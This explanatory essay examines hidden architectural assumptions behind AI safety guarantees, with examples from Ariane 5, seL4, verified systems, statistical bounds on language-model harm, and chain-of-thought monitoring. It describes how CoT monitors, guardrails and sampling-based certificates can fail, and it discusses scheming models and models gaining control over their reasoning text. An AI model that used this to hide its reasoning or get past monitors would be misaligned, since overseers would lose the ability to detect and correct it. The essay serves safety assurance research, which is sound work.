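# Hidden architectural assumptions in AI safety guarantees

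## What a safety guarantee assumes about the system it describes

A safety guarantee is a claim that an AI system will stay within some bound of harm or error. It may rest on a proof, a statistical bound or a structured argument, but it always applies to a particular kind of system. It may assume that the system writes its output from left to right, remembers nothing beyond the visible text, keeps the same internal parameters after testing, or sends users the output of the same model that the testers examined. Such premises about how a system computes, stores state or passes information are architectural assumptions. Authors often leave them unwritten because every system they had in mind satisfied them, and people keep citing the guarantee after designs change.

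The problem is older than AI. On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off its path about 40 seconds into the flight sequence, broke up and exploded. The Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to the unit that measures the rocket's attitude and motion. Engineers had reused its software from Ariane 4 almost unchanged. One instruction converted a 64-bit number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The engineers had identified seven variables that might overflow. They protected only four, reasoning that the other three, including this one, were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. That was true for Ariane 4, whose trajectory could not push the variable to the limit in the first 40 seconds. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed much faster, so the conversion failed and the unit shut down. The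 backup, which ran the same code, had stopped 72 milliseconds earlier.

Project partners had agreed at several contractual levels to leave the variable unprotected, but the source code gave no justification for the decision, and the volume of documents left the assumption "essentially obscured, though not deliberately, from any external review". The partners had also agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the inertial reference unit's specification, so the unit was never tested against it. The Inquiry Board added that nobody had fully analysed which values the variable could take after lift-off, so the reasoning was correct for Ariane 4 but not especially careful. The Board wanted every mission-critical device to carry a declaration of its operating limits.

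A similar dispute arose in AI safety in September 2026, when *The Information* reported that OpenAI's model Astra uses "recurrent depth", meaning that it runs the same layers several times before it produces any output. AI companies watch for unauthorised actions partly by reading the reasoning text that models write. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that critics feared the design would move some of that reasoning out of the text. OpenAI researchers replied that they had limited the technique to keep the reasoning legible. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. In *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, Hashim (2026) reads this figure as evidence that the model must still write down much of its reasoning.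 OpenAI had not officially confirmed the design when Raschka reviewed the evidence in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*. The argument for trusting the reasoning text was sound for one type of network, and the people who relied on it now had to ask whether they were still dealing with that type.

### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own number in a fixed vocabulary. The model turns each input token into a long list of numbers, called its embedding vector, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Nearly all leading models are transformers, in which each layer has two main parts. Attention moves information between positions in the text, and a feedforward network works on each position separately. The model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, often many billions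 of them.

Attention works by matching. From its current vector, each position $t$ computes a query $q_t$, a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$. It compares its query with the keys of the positions it may draw on and turns the results into proportions:

$$\alpha_{t,s} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_s/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{r \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_r/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad s \le t,$$

where $d$ is the length of the key vectors. Position $t$ then receives the mixture $\sum_{s \le t} \alpha_{t,s} v_s$. The condition $s \le t$ is the causal mask: each token draws only on itself and the tokens before it. The fifth token can use tokens one to five and never the sixth. In training, the mask keeps the model from looking up the very token it is supposed to predict. In use, it has a further consequence, which is that nothing written later can alter the vectors the model has already computed for earlier text.

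Because the earlier keys and values don't change, the server can store them in a key-value cache and reuse them for every new token instead of running the whole text through the network again. As long as the mask is in place, the cache greatly reduces computation without changing the result, apart from small rounding differences. Without the mask, each new token would change all the earlier vectors, so the stored ones would be out of date. The cache is also a form of memory, made of internal vectors that no user sees.

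At the last position the top layer yields a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ in the vocabulary. These scores become probabilities,

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/\tau)},$$

and a separate piece of software, the sampler, uses them to choose an actual token. The setting $\tau$, the temperature, controls how adventurous the choice is. At $\tau = 1$ the sampler follows the model's own probabilities; as $\tau$ approaches zero it takes the top-scoring token every time. The system appends the chosen token to the text and starts again. One trip through the layers is a forward pass, and a reply of 500 tokens takes about 500 of them. The context window is the stretch of text, prompt and reply together, that the model can draw on at once.

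A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many calculation steps it can do in sequence. Models get round this limit by writing down intermediate results and reading them back. Reasoning text written before an answer or action is called a chain of thought, and developers now train models specifically to produce it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why this text matters for oversight. Inside a transformer, information moves from earlier layers to later ones and from earlier tokens to later ones. It can return to earlier layers only through a token that the model writes and then reads as input. A long enough calculation in which each step needs the result of the one before therefore has to pass through the written text, where somebody can read it. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen,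 Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures how long is long enough using opaque serial depth, the length of the longest computation that passes through no readable step.

### The general form of a guarantee

Strip away the details and most guarantees have the same shape:

$$\text{if } A_1, A_2, \ldots, A_n \text{ hold, then } P(H) \le \varepsilon.$$

Here $H$ is a specified harm in a given use and period, and $\varepsilon$ is the upper bound on its probability. The bound is zero for a proof that the harm never happens and a small positive number for a statistical test.

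When one of the assumptions is false, harm does not follow. What goes is the reason for believing the bound. Write $A$ for "all the assumptions hold" and read the guarantee as a limit on the chance of harm given $A$. Then

$$P(H) = P(H \mid A)\,P(A) + P(H \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A) \;\le\; \varepsilon + \sum_{i=1}^{n} P(\text{not } A_i).$$

The inequality uses the worst case, in which harm is certain once any assumption fails. Suppose that $\varepsilon$ is one in a million and that an assessor is 99% sure of the only assumption. The overall bound is then slightly more than one in a hundred, about ten thousand times larger than $\varepsilon$. With five assumptions at 99% each, the bound is about one in twenty. Once $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than the sum on the right, reducing it further barely changes the bound.

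A hidden assumption is a term missing from that sum. For an architectural assumption, $P(\text{not } A_i)$ expresses the assessor's doubt about a fact of the design, such as whether the deployed system has a causal mask. This probability can jump from nearly zero to one when an engineer ships a new version.

A guarantee about a whole system is usually presented as a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and they are now also used in fields such as aviation, car-making and healthcare. Engineers in all these fields update the safety case from the start of development until decommissioning. Feakins and colleagues complain that AI safety cases mostly justify a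 single decision to deploy, after the fact. This matters for architecture because an argument that nobody revisits will not account for later design changes. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) describes safety cases as an aspiration and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI models as they are in aviation or nuclear power.

### What makes an assumption architectural, and what makes it hidden

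A guarantee usually needs several kinds of premises. One example is the claim that a monitor reading an agent's reasoning text will catch nearly every sabotage attempt.

| Kind of assumption | What the claim might need | How it could become false |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | The agent reports its reasoning honestly | Further training shifts its habits |
| Capability | The agent cannot work out a plan of sabotage without writing it down | A better-trained model of the same design can |
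| People and procedure | Staff respond to the monitor's alarms | Nobody is on duty at night |
| Architectural | Written text is the only thing that carries a plan from one session to the next | A developer adds a memory that stores internal vectors |

The last row differs from the first two because an architectural premise holds or fails regardless of the network's weights. If the causal mask prevents a token from drawing on a later one, no amount of training can change that. Honesty and inability depend on the particular weights, so two models with identical designs can differ in both.

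*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) states its assumptions openly, which makes it a useful example for practising telling the kinds apart. It considers giving an AI the goal of shutting itself down by breaking out of an inner enclosure and pressing a button, so that an escape serves as a warning. It describes each AI by a list of its capabilities and sketches a theorem that, under four conditions, people will never create an AI with dangerous capabilities. The first condition is a capability assumption, that some level of capability below the dangerous one is enough to break out of the enclosure. The second is behavioural, that an AI at an intermediate level will choose to break out and press the button. The other two are about people. Developers will try such an AI, and finish evaluating it, before they try anything stronger, and they will stop after the escape.

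None of the four conditions is architectural, but the theorem needs at least one architectural premise. Suppose that developers evaluate a model at the intermediate level and later connect it to new tools, or to a memory that accumulates across tasks. Its capabilities may rise to the dangerous level even though nobody has created a new AI. The argument can exclude this only if the system's connections and stored state stay as they were during evaluation, which none of the four conditions requires. This gap is not a serious fault, since the paper calls its own assumptions rather strong and presents the exercise as an attempt to make them explicit. But it does show that architectural premises are easy to miss, even in a deliberate search for assumptions.

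An architectural assumption is hidden if it meets two tests. It meets the dependence test if the chance of harm can exceed $\varepsilon$ when the assumption is false and every written premise is true. Otherwise, the guarantee does not depend on it. It meets the omission test if the argument, as a reviewer receives it, neither states nor implies it. An assumption that is stated or implied there is an ordinary one, open to challenge. The Ariane 4 trajectory assumption meets both tests. Although the partners knew about the decision, it meets the omission test because reviewers could not find it in the argument they received.

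By this standard, the best-known argument for reading chains of thought has no hidden premise in its original form. Korbak and colleagues attribute the need for written reasoning to the transformer, and they list new architectures among the developments that could remove that need. The premise meets the dependence test because the conclusion can fail if the design changes, but it does not meet the omission test because the paper states it. The premise becomes hidden when someone repeats the result as "models have to think out loud on hard problems" without mentioning the transformer. An assessor therefore has to run the omission test on the text that supports the decision at hand, not on the paper that it cites.

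### Where the assumptions sit

Sorting architectural assumptions by the part of the system they describe is useful because different people control different parts, and the evidence needed to check an assumption depends on the part.

The computation graph shows which quantities feed into which as the model produces its output. It reflects left-to-right generation, the causal mask, and the number of times each layer runs per token. Raschka describes Ouro-Thinking 2.6B, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance that stores weights for 48 layers but sends each token through the whole stack four times, for 192 layer applications. An assessor who inferred the depth of computation from the stored weights would underestimate it by a factor of four. The model is a looped transformer, as Astra reportedly is.

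Stored state is whatever survives from one step to the next: the visible text, the key-value cache, any long-term memory, and the weights. Guarantees tend to assume that only the visible text outlasts a session and that the weights don't change after testing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that their limit on hidden computation depends on the form of the memory. Readable notes leave that limit unchanged. But if the memory holds internal vectors that the model can read, process further and write back, the size of the network and the length of the text no longer set any limit, because each query can continue the hidden computation from the one before. A product description that mentions only "memory" could mean either kind.

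The sampler and serving software turn the model's probabilities into the text users see. Safety guarantees usually assume that this text comes from the tested model under the tested settings. Suppose that after a certain prompt the model gives a probability of 1% to a token that opens a harmful reply, and 60% to one that opens a harmless reply. Testers who set the temperature to zero can repeat the prompt a million times and never see the harmful reply. Users at a temperature of one will see it about once in a hundred tries, even though the weights are the same and the testers accurately reported what they ran.

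Finally, a safety guarantee assumes a boundary between the system and the world. An AI agent is a model inside a scaffold, the code that calls the model repeatedly, assembles its input and carries out its actions. *AI Safety* (2026) treats the boundary as relative. The system under assurance may be the model alone or an agent with its scaffold and guardrails, and the whole assembly can become the system under assurance one level up. A guarantee about the inner system applies to the outer one only if the added parts introduce nothing that matters to the argument for it.

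An outside review of a Google DeepMind safety case found this kind of failure. DeepMind had argued that a model could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing aims its developers do not share. The argument required only that the model lack either stealth or situational awareness, which is knowledge of its own circumstances. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) objects that a model with stealth but no situational awareness could still do severe harm, because the relevant information might appear in its context window. Even if the capability claim is true of the weights, the argument also assumes that the model's input does not supply the missing knowledge, which is a premise about the system's boundary. The reviewers also found that DeepMind's reasoning covered only one route to harm in one internal setting, while its top-level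 claim was that the model could not cause severe harm even if misaligned. Because that claim did not include the restriction, anyone applying it to another setting would not have seen that the reasoning was limited.

### Two borderline cases

Suppose a network can handle 131,072 tokens at once, but the operator's policy caps each request at 32,768. If a safety guarantee relies on that cap, is that an assumption about the architecture or about people?

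A limit on request length can be both an architectural and a procedural assumption, so it is best written as two premises. "No request exceeds 32,768 tokens" is architectural because it describes how information enters the model, and whether it is true doesn't depend on the weights. "The operator will not raise the cap" is procedural. An assessor can check the first premise by sending a request that is too long, but checking the second requires finding out who can edit the setting and whether an edit triggers a new review. The second check matters because raising the cap may take only a one-line configuration change, with no training or model release, and so may not trigger any of the events that normally prompt a developer to test again.

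Whether the cap on tokens matters depends on the guarantee. For the largest version of Gemma 3, a family of models from Google, Brown-Cohen and colleagues bound the longest hidden computation at $11{,}322 + 20\log_2 T$ elementary steps, where $T$ is the number of tokens. Raising $T$ from 32,768 to 131,072 increases the bound from 11,622 to 11,662 steps, about a third of one percent, which would barely affect a guarantee about hidden computation. But a fourfold increase in the cap could remove the only reason to believe that an agent can never have all of a company's access records in view at once, if that reason is that the records do not fit in the window. The dependence test should give opposite answers in these two cases, because it tests whether a particular conclusion depends on a particular premise.

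The other hard case is a habit from training that looks like a limit of the design. Korbak and colleagues distinguish a model's necessity to think out loud, when it cannot complete the task otherwise, from its propensity to do so, when it could manage without the text but writes it anyway. The text looks the same in both cases. Their "externalized reasoning property" combines two claims. For sufficiently difficult tasks, a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory, and by default humans can understand what it writes there. The first claim rests on the transformer's design, but the second rests on training on human language, and different training could erode that readability without any change to the architecture.

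Experiments can partly show whether a model needs its written reasoning or produces it out of habit. If the model still succeeds at the same tasks when it is forbidden to write any reasoning, the text was a habit. If it fails, these weights needed the text for these tasks. That is a limit of capability rather than architecture, because a better-trained model of the same design might succeed. Only an argument that covers every possible setting of the weights can establish an architectural limit, and such limits are loose. The Gemma bound allows more than eleven thousand sequential steps between one token and the next, but it does not show how many of them a trained model uses effectively. Today's models are unable to do many things that their design does not forbid, and a guarantee that relies on one of these inabilities needs fresh evidence for each new model, even when the architecture has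 not changed.

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, draws on the institute's own tests of models before release and reports a weakening in several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable, meaning that an overseer can tell what they are doing. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that models reason better without written text when their underlying network predicts ordinary text more accurately, which every developer is aiming for with or without a new design. Some changes of architecture have the same effect. The study also finds that some kinds of training can increase a model's control over what its chain of thought contains. OpenAI's researchers call both abilities, reasoning without text and controlling the chain of thought, imperfect proxies for monitorability,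 but they expect monitoring through the chain of thought to get harder as models grow more capable.

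## What formal proofs and statistical bounds take for granted

A theorem about an AI system depends not only on its stated conditions but also on how it defines the system, what it counts as harm, and sometimes a fact that the proof uses but the theorem's statement omits. Stated conditions ought to make a theorem the easiest kind of safety argument to search for hidden assumptions, but a reader also has to check the definitions and the proof.

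Programmers who verify software met this problem first. In formal verification, they write a precise specification of what a program should do and prove that the program meets it for every input the specification covers, while a computer checks each step. The proof still depends on things nobody has proved correct, such as the specification itself, the compiler, the operating system and the hardware, which are together called the trusted computing base.

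### Where verified software goes wrong

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of the same data on several servers, and each has a machine-checked proof that the servers give consistent answers. The team found 16 bugs by reading the code and by running the servers while a test tool duplicated and reordered network packets and interrupted writes to disk.

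Eleven of the bugs lay in or around the shim layer, the thin, unverified code that connects the verified program to the network and the disk. Verdi's shim treated the result of a single read from a network connection as a client's whole request. Networks often deliver a request in pieces, and a partial request crashed the server. Chapar used an algorithm designed for a reliable network but sent its updates by UDP, which can lose or duplicate packets, so a repeated packet could overwrite new data with old. Chapar's developers answered, correctly, that consistency is guaranteed if the communication properties in their formal model hold. By the omission test, their premise was an ordinary assumption stated in the model, and the code around the proof violated it.

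Another Verdi bug is a closer example of a hidden assumption. When a server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, a function generated from verified code ran out of stack memory and crashed the leading server. The function was logically correct, but the verification did not cover its memory use.

Two bugs were in specifications. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of IronFleet to disable the code that stops a server from carrying out the same request twice, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers replied that their understanding of linearizability, the consistency property they had proved, did not include that protection. An application programmer who thought it did would have relied on an unproved guarantee. The last three bugs were in the verification tools. One made IronFleet's build tool report success for any program, even one containing a false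 assertion, whenever the underlying prover crashed. Another, a mix of 32-bit and 64-bit files in the distributed package, made the prover crash.

Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months and found no bugs in the verified protocols, which are hard to get right. They also read a year of bug reports from four unverified systems in practical use and found that 12 of the 555 bugs were in protocols. They warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems are far larger and the team searched them differently. Three verified prototypes are also a small sample. Still, the proofs held for the parts they covered, and the failures clustered in interface components, which typically run to a few hundred lines.

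The same kind of failure occurred this year in cryptography. Symbolic Software (2026) describes a formally verified library that produced wrong outputs because of a bug in its "intrinsics" layer, an internal component that the verified code depended on. Symbolic Software writes as a critic of the developer, but its main point is fair. Knowing that the fault was in a lower layer does not help people whose systems received the wrong outputs.

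### Two proofs with published limits

The developers of seL4, a small operating-system kernel that keeps programs from interfering with one another, publish a list of everything their proof leaves to trust. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the proof reaches down to the C code and, on some processors, to the binary code that the machine runs. It holds if:

- about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code (on ARM processors) are correct;
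- the hardware behaves as the formal model predicts, with nobody tampering with it;
- the code that manages the processor's caches and address tables does its job;
- the boot code, about 1,200 lines, leaves the kernel in the right starting state;
- no device writes directly to memory in a way that damages the kernel.

The last condition concerns direct memory access, which lets a network card or disk controller write to memory without going through the processor. A faulty device could overwrite the kernel even if every kernel instruction was correct. The proof therefore depends on the layout of the whole machine, and anyone who adds such a device has to verify its driver for the proof to still hold. The proof that secrets do not leak also does not cover timing, so a program might still learn something from how long an operation takes.

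In the seL4 list, the developers also acknowledge a weaker spot where "you have to trust us". The hardware that separates programs' memory can also affect how the kernel reads its own memory. The developers worked out by hand which conditions prevent problems, but the proof checker does not require that set of conditions to be complete.

Verifying seL4 took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic published a much broader set of proofs. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with a partner called Theorem, in which Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs software on generated inputs to try to make it crash. *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (EconoTimes, 2026)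 reports that the proofs cover 239 OSS-Fuzz test programs and show that each would exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

This result is far stronger than testing because it covers every permitted input, not just the ones someone tried. It holds only if the inputs are smaller than 64 megabytes, the program runs in a single thread, and the computer matches a model of Linux on a RISC-V chip. It also applies only to the test programs, so it doesn't cover an application that calls the same library in another way. Shortening the result to "AI proved 123 libraries safe" hides these four stated assumptions.

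The choice of chip matters because most laptops and servers use x86 processors. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, calls x86 notably harder to model than RISC-V. Eight days after Anthropic's announcement, Leip announced a machine-checked proof covering an entire x86 program as it runs under Linux. This proof does not extend the 123 proofs to x86, but it shows that other people can work on the processor limitation.

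If AI keeps making proofs easier to produce, more of the remaining risk will lie in their assumptions. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that the bottleneck has already moved from constructing proofs to choosing the specification, the model and the assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar also support it.

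### A language model as a mathematical function

A kernel has a specification that a programmer can write down. For a language model, nobody has a formal specification of "harmless", and the output is random, so researchers try to bound a probability. In July 2026, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, gave one of the clearest mathematical statements of the problem. Let $V$ be the vocabulary and $\Delta(V)$ the set of all ways to spread probability over it. A language model with fixed parameters $\theta$ is then a function

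$$\mathcal{M}: V^C \longrightarrow \Delta(V),$$

which takes exactly $C$ tokens, the context length, and returns a probability for every possible next token. Each new token pushes the oldest one out, so the context always holds $C$ tokens. This is the rolling context. Generation stops after $L$ tokens or at an end marker, and a reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ has the probability

$$\Pr(y \mid x) = \prod_{\ell=1}^{L} \mathcal{M}(s^{(\ell-1)})[y_\ell],$$

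where $s^{(\ell-1)}$ is the rolling context just before token $\ell$.

Harm here means a set of undesired replies such that if a reply is in the set, so is every longer reply that begins with it. The acceptable replies are therefore prefix-closed, meaning that every opening stretch of an acceptable reply is also acceptable. Since nobody can list all harmful replies, a judge (a list of forbidden words, a classifier or a person) labels each text harmful or harmless. The unknown $p$ is the probability that the judge labels the reply to one particular prompt harmful.

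Almost every part of this definition rules out some way of building or running the system.

| Part of the definition | What it presupposes | A system that would not fit |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed parameters $\theta$ | The weights are the same for every sample and in later use | A model that keeps learning from its users |
| Input from $V^C$ | The last $C$ tokens settle the next-token probabilities | A model with a memory of internal vectors |
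| One new token, added at the end | The system writes left to right and never revises | A text diffusion model, which drafts many tokens at once and revises them |
| A draw from $\mathcal{M}$'s own probabilities | The sampler uses the settings under analysis | A server running at another temperature |
| The oldest token drops out | Text leaves the context in this way only | An agent whose scaffold replaces old text with a summary |
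| Harmful replies stay harmful | Later text cannot undo the harm | A service that corrects a draft before showing it |

The sampler is the least visible of these premises. The definition doesn't mention temperature, but the algorithm that computes the bound takes it as an input, along with a cutoff that discards all but the $K$ most likely tokens. In one experiment, Nazeri and colleagues asked Meta's Llama 3.1 8B for ways to rob a bank and used a word list to flag harmful replies. At temperatures from 0.2 to 0.6, the list flagged none of the few dozen sampled replies. At a temperature of 1.0, with a cutoff of ten tokens, it flagged 8.6%. The weights were identical, so $p$ depends on the sampler as well as the model.

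### A lower bound and an upper bound

The "sound" bound in the paper's title comes from treating all possible replies as a tree. Each node has one branch for every token in the vocabulary, and the probability of reaching a node is the product of the probabilities along the path. With 100,000 tokens and replies of 128 tokens, the tree has $10^{640}$ endpoints. No computer can examine them all, but examining a few paths is enough to put a lower bound on $p$. Suppose the model opens with a certain token 2% of the time and then continues with a harmful phrase 30% of the time. That path alone contributes 0.6%, so $p$ is at least 0.6% whatever the rest of the tree contains. Because a harmful reply stays harmful however it continues, the search can stop at the first harmful node and count all its continuations too.

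To find such paths quickly, the algorithm follows a direction in the model's internal vectors that is associated with harmful replies. If the direction is a poor guide, the search misses harmful paths and the bound is weaker, but still true. The bound's validity does depend on the rule that harm is permanent. A word list satisfies this rule because a forbidden word stays in the text. A person judging whole replies might break it, for example by rating a reply harmless because it gives dangerous advice and then retracts it. The algorithm would still count every continuation of the advice as harmful, including the retractions, so its total could exceed the true $p$.

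This bound holds with certainty, but it is a lower bound on harm, so it can only show that a model is unsafe. It can also be very loose. In the bank-robbery experiment at a temperature of 1.0 with the ten-token cutoff, the tree search showed only that $p$ was at least four in a billion, while ordinary sampling showed with 95% confidence that it was above 2.4%. Tree search is most useful where sampling finds nothing. In several experiments, it found harmful replies too rare to appear in a small sample.

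A safety guarantee needs the opposite, an upper bound on harm. For that, Nazeri and colleagues use the Clopper–Pearson interval, a statistical method from 1934. If the true failure rate is $q$, the chance that $n$ independent replies are all clean is $(1-q)^n$. A high $q$ makes a clean run unlikely, so the method takes as its upper limit the value of $q$ at which that chance falls to a chosen small number. For an interval with confidence $1-\alpha$ and no failures, the limit is

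$$\bar{p} = 1 - \left(\frac{\alpha}{2}\right)^{1/n}.$$

The experiments allowed only 1,000 generated tokens per setting, enough for about 11 to 95 replies. In settings where no reply failed, the upper limits on the failure rate ranged from about 4% to 28%. More sampling would tighten these limits, but every such limit assumes that the replies are independent.

### What C-SafeGen needs from its data

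Kang, Chen and Li (2026) also aim for an upper bound in *C-SafeGen*, published in October. They pair a fixed language model with a fixed guardrail, a separate model that estimates how likely a reply is to be safe. The risk of a reply is one minus that estimate. As the language model writes, the guardrail checks each "claim", a stretch of text that ends at a natural break such as a full stop. If a claim looks too risky, the system goes back to the end of the previous claim and tries again.

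To certify the arrangement, testers run $N$ calibration prompts through it and average the risk scores. They then calculate how much higher the true average could plausibly be. One of the two formulas that Kang and colleagues use finds the bound $r$ from

$$h(\hat{R}, r) = \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{N}, \qquad h(a,b) = a\ln\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b},$$

where $\hat{R}$ is the measured average, $1-\delta$ is the confidence, and $h$ measures how surprising an average of $a$ would be if the true average were $b$. The other formula uses the binomial distribution, and the final bound is the smaller of the two results. An average risk of 2% over 500 prompts gives a bound a little under 4% at 95% confidence.

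The theorem's statement includes no condition on the calibration prompts, but its proof uses the Hoeffding and Bentkus inequalities, which in this form require independent draws from a single distribution. The bound applies to actual use only if users' prompts also come from that distribution. Kang and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that new kinds of query or attack may undermine the guarantee. They tested attacks tuned against the language model. An attacker with access to the finished service could also tune prompts against the guardrail, which would produce a different distribution from the one measured in the tests.

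The inequalities limit only the average risk across replies, but the theorem also reads as if it limited the risk of each one. Suppose 5% of replies have a risk of 1 and the rest have a risk of 0. With enough calibration data, the bound settles just above 5%, far below the risk of those 5% of replies.

The guardrail model both filters the replies and scores those that get through, so a kind of harm it cannot recognise passes the filter and adds nothing to the measured risk. The appendix acknowledges that the certificate depends heavily on the guardrail's quality. More calibration prompts would not help, because they would only give a more precise estimate of the risk as the guardrail scores it.

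Kang and colleagues describe the certification as "black-box", meaning that testers need only inputs and outputs. But their method of generating text also reads token probabilities to find where claims end, and when the system gets stuck, it disturbs the vectors in the key-value cache to produce something different. A customer who can only send and receive text could therefore measure a service's risk this way but could not add the protective generation method to it.

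C-SafeGen does state one premise openly, the "claim risk cascade", which holds that an unsafe early claim makes the whole reply unsafe. Nazeri and colleagues build the same rule into their definition of harm. Kang and colleagues use it to prove a second result, that going back and retrying gives the same mix of replies as generating complete replies and discarding the unsafe ones. This result needs another condition, which they do not mention. Suppose the model opens half its replies with claim A and half with claim B, both safe, and that 90% of continuations are unsafe after A but none are after B. Discarding unsafe replies leaves a set in which about 91% open with B. Retrying one claim at a time keeps A in half of all replies, because the system never goes back past a claim that the guardrail has approved. The two methods agree in general only if the chance of passing the guardrail's checks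 is the same along every safe path. The error does not affect the risk bound, which testers measure on the finished system, but the retrying method can favour openings that tend to lead to unsafe claims.

### Three thousand clean samples

Suppose that a developer reports: "We drew 3,000 independent samples and all were clean, so with 95% confidence the failure rate is below about 0.1%." The arithmetic is correct. Setting $(1-q)^{3000}$ equal to 0.05 gives

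$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/3000} \approx 0.000998,$$

or just under 0.1%. C-SafeGen's formula gives the same figure when the measured risk is zero. The Clopper–Pearson formula gives 0.123%, because it reserves half of the 5% for errors in the other direction. What remains is to ask which words in the sentence describe the system.

The most demanding assumption is that the samples are independent. Nothing from one sample can affect the next, so the system cannot carry a memory between conversations. Independence also requires randomness. At a temperature of zero, asking the same question 3,000 times normally gives 3,000 copies of one reply. That counts as one sample, and one sample with no failure gives an upper bound of 95% on the failure rate. Similarly, if testers take 50 replies from each of 60 long conversations, and the replies within a conversation always succeed or fail together, there are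 only 60 independent samples, and the bound rises from 0.1% to 4.9%.

A statistical bound based on sampled replies also assumes that every reply came from one system, with the same weights, sampler settings and surrounding software, and that users will get that system too. If a provider sends some requests to a cheaper variant, the testers may have seen only some of the systems in use.

A "clean" label means the judge found nothing wrong. If the judge misses nine failures in ten, 3,000 clean labels support an upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate. The judge also cannot see the harm when a reply looks harmless but changes a stored memory that affects a later session.

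"The failure rate" implies a single, stable rate. The reported figure is a per-reply average over the prompts the testers chose. A service that sends a million replies a day could stay within the bound and still fail almost a thousand times daily. If the system learns from its users, the actual rate may drift while the reported figure stays the same.

"95% confidence" describes the testing procedure. If the true failure rate were 0.1% or higher, 3,000 tests would all pass at most about 5% of the time. That reasoning fails if the developer tests twenty versions and reports only the one that passed, because about one in twenty versions with a 0.1% failure rate will pass by luck.

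Extra testing cannot make up for doubt about the assumptions behind a statistical bound. An assessor who is only 99% sure that the samples were independent has to add a full percentage point to a 0.1% bound, however many more samples show no failures. Checking whether the system keeps a memory between sessions would probably take less effort and help more.

### The case for explicit premises

These assumptions don't make proofs worse than the alternatives. An informal argument that a model is safe also depends on the model's weights, memory and sampler, and usually contains no definition where a reader could look for them. The seL4 developers defend their proof by arguing that a complete list of assumptions lets people check a few specific, understandable items instead of trusting many thousands of lines of code.

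The seL4 developers' tools help keep their list of assumptions complete. According to *Which code is verified?*, a developer's explanation on the project's forum, the prover starts from the kernel's entry points and follows everything they call. Each function it reaches must have either a proof or an explicit assumption, or the proof fails. Researchers can also work on removing an explicit assumption. The team's original paper, *seL4*, assumed that the compiler was correct, but the developers have since verified the compiler's output directly for some processors and no longer need that assumption for them.

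A failed premise is also easier to find when the proof has narrowed the search. Because Fonseca and colleagues knew which parts of each system had proofs, they could build a test kit that concentrated on where those parts meet the rest of the system. It detects 13 of the 16 bugs. They attribute the reliability of the verified parts to the fact that such a part can violate a proved property only if a programmer's mistake coincides with a matching mistake in the specification or the verifier. Engineers use the term assume-guarantee contract for a guarantee that depends on the surrounding parts working as required. When something breaks, they can use the contract to work out which part to examine.

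However, a proof guarantees nothing when its conditions are not met. A single duplicated packet violated the conditions of Chapar's theorem, and nothing in the theorem indicated how bad the result would be. Stating conditions precisely also takes discipline. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) admits to being tempted to oversimplify for a larger audience and reports that the team behind a set of verified libraries is rewriting its documentation to describe the guarantees more precisely.

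The two language-model papers have less protection than seL4 because their proofs are ordinary mathematical prose. If Kang and colleagues had written theirs for a proof checker, they would have had to state independence as a condition of the first theorem, and the checker would have rejected the argument about retrying. AI is making that kind of formalisation easy enough to expect. But a proof checker cannot determine whether the model behind a commercial service is the function $\mathcal{M}$. Someone has to inspect the running system to establish which weights it loads, what its sampler does and what it stores between requests.

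## Readable reasoning and the limit on hidden computation

Nobody can yet prove that a large language model is harmless, but its developer can read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes while it works. A monitor, usually another AI model, reads this text and flags signs that the model intends to misbehave. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that this can be far more effective than monitoring only a model's actions and outputs.

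The best-known case for relying on such monitors comes from Korbak and colleagues, some forty researchers from rival companies, universities and public institutes. Written out in full, it needs five premises:

1. Serious misbehaviour takes long serial reasoning, in which each step uses the result of the step before.
2. The model can do that much serial reasoning only by writing text and reading it back.
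3. The text means what a human reader would take it to mean.
4. Training has not pushed the text away from that meaning.
5. Someone reads the text and acts on what it reveals.

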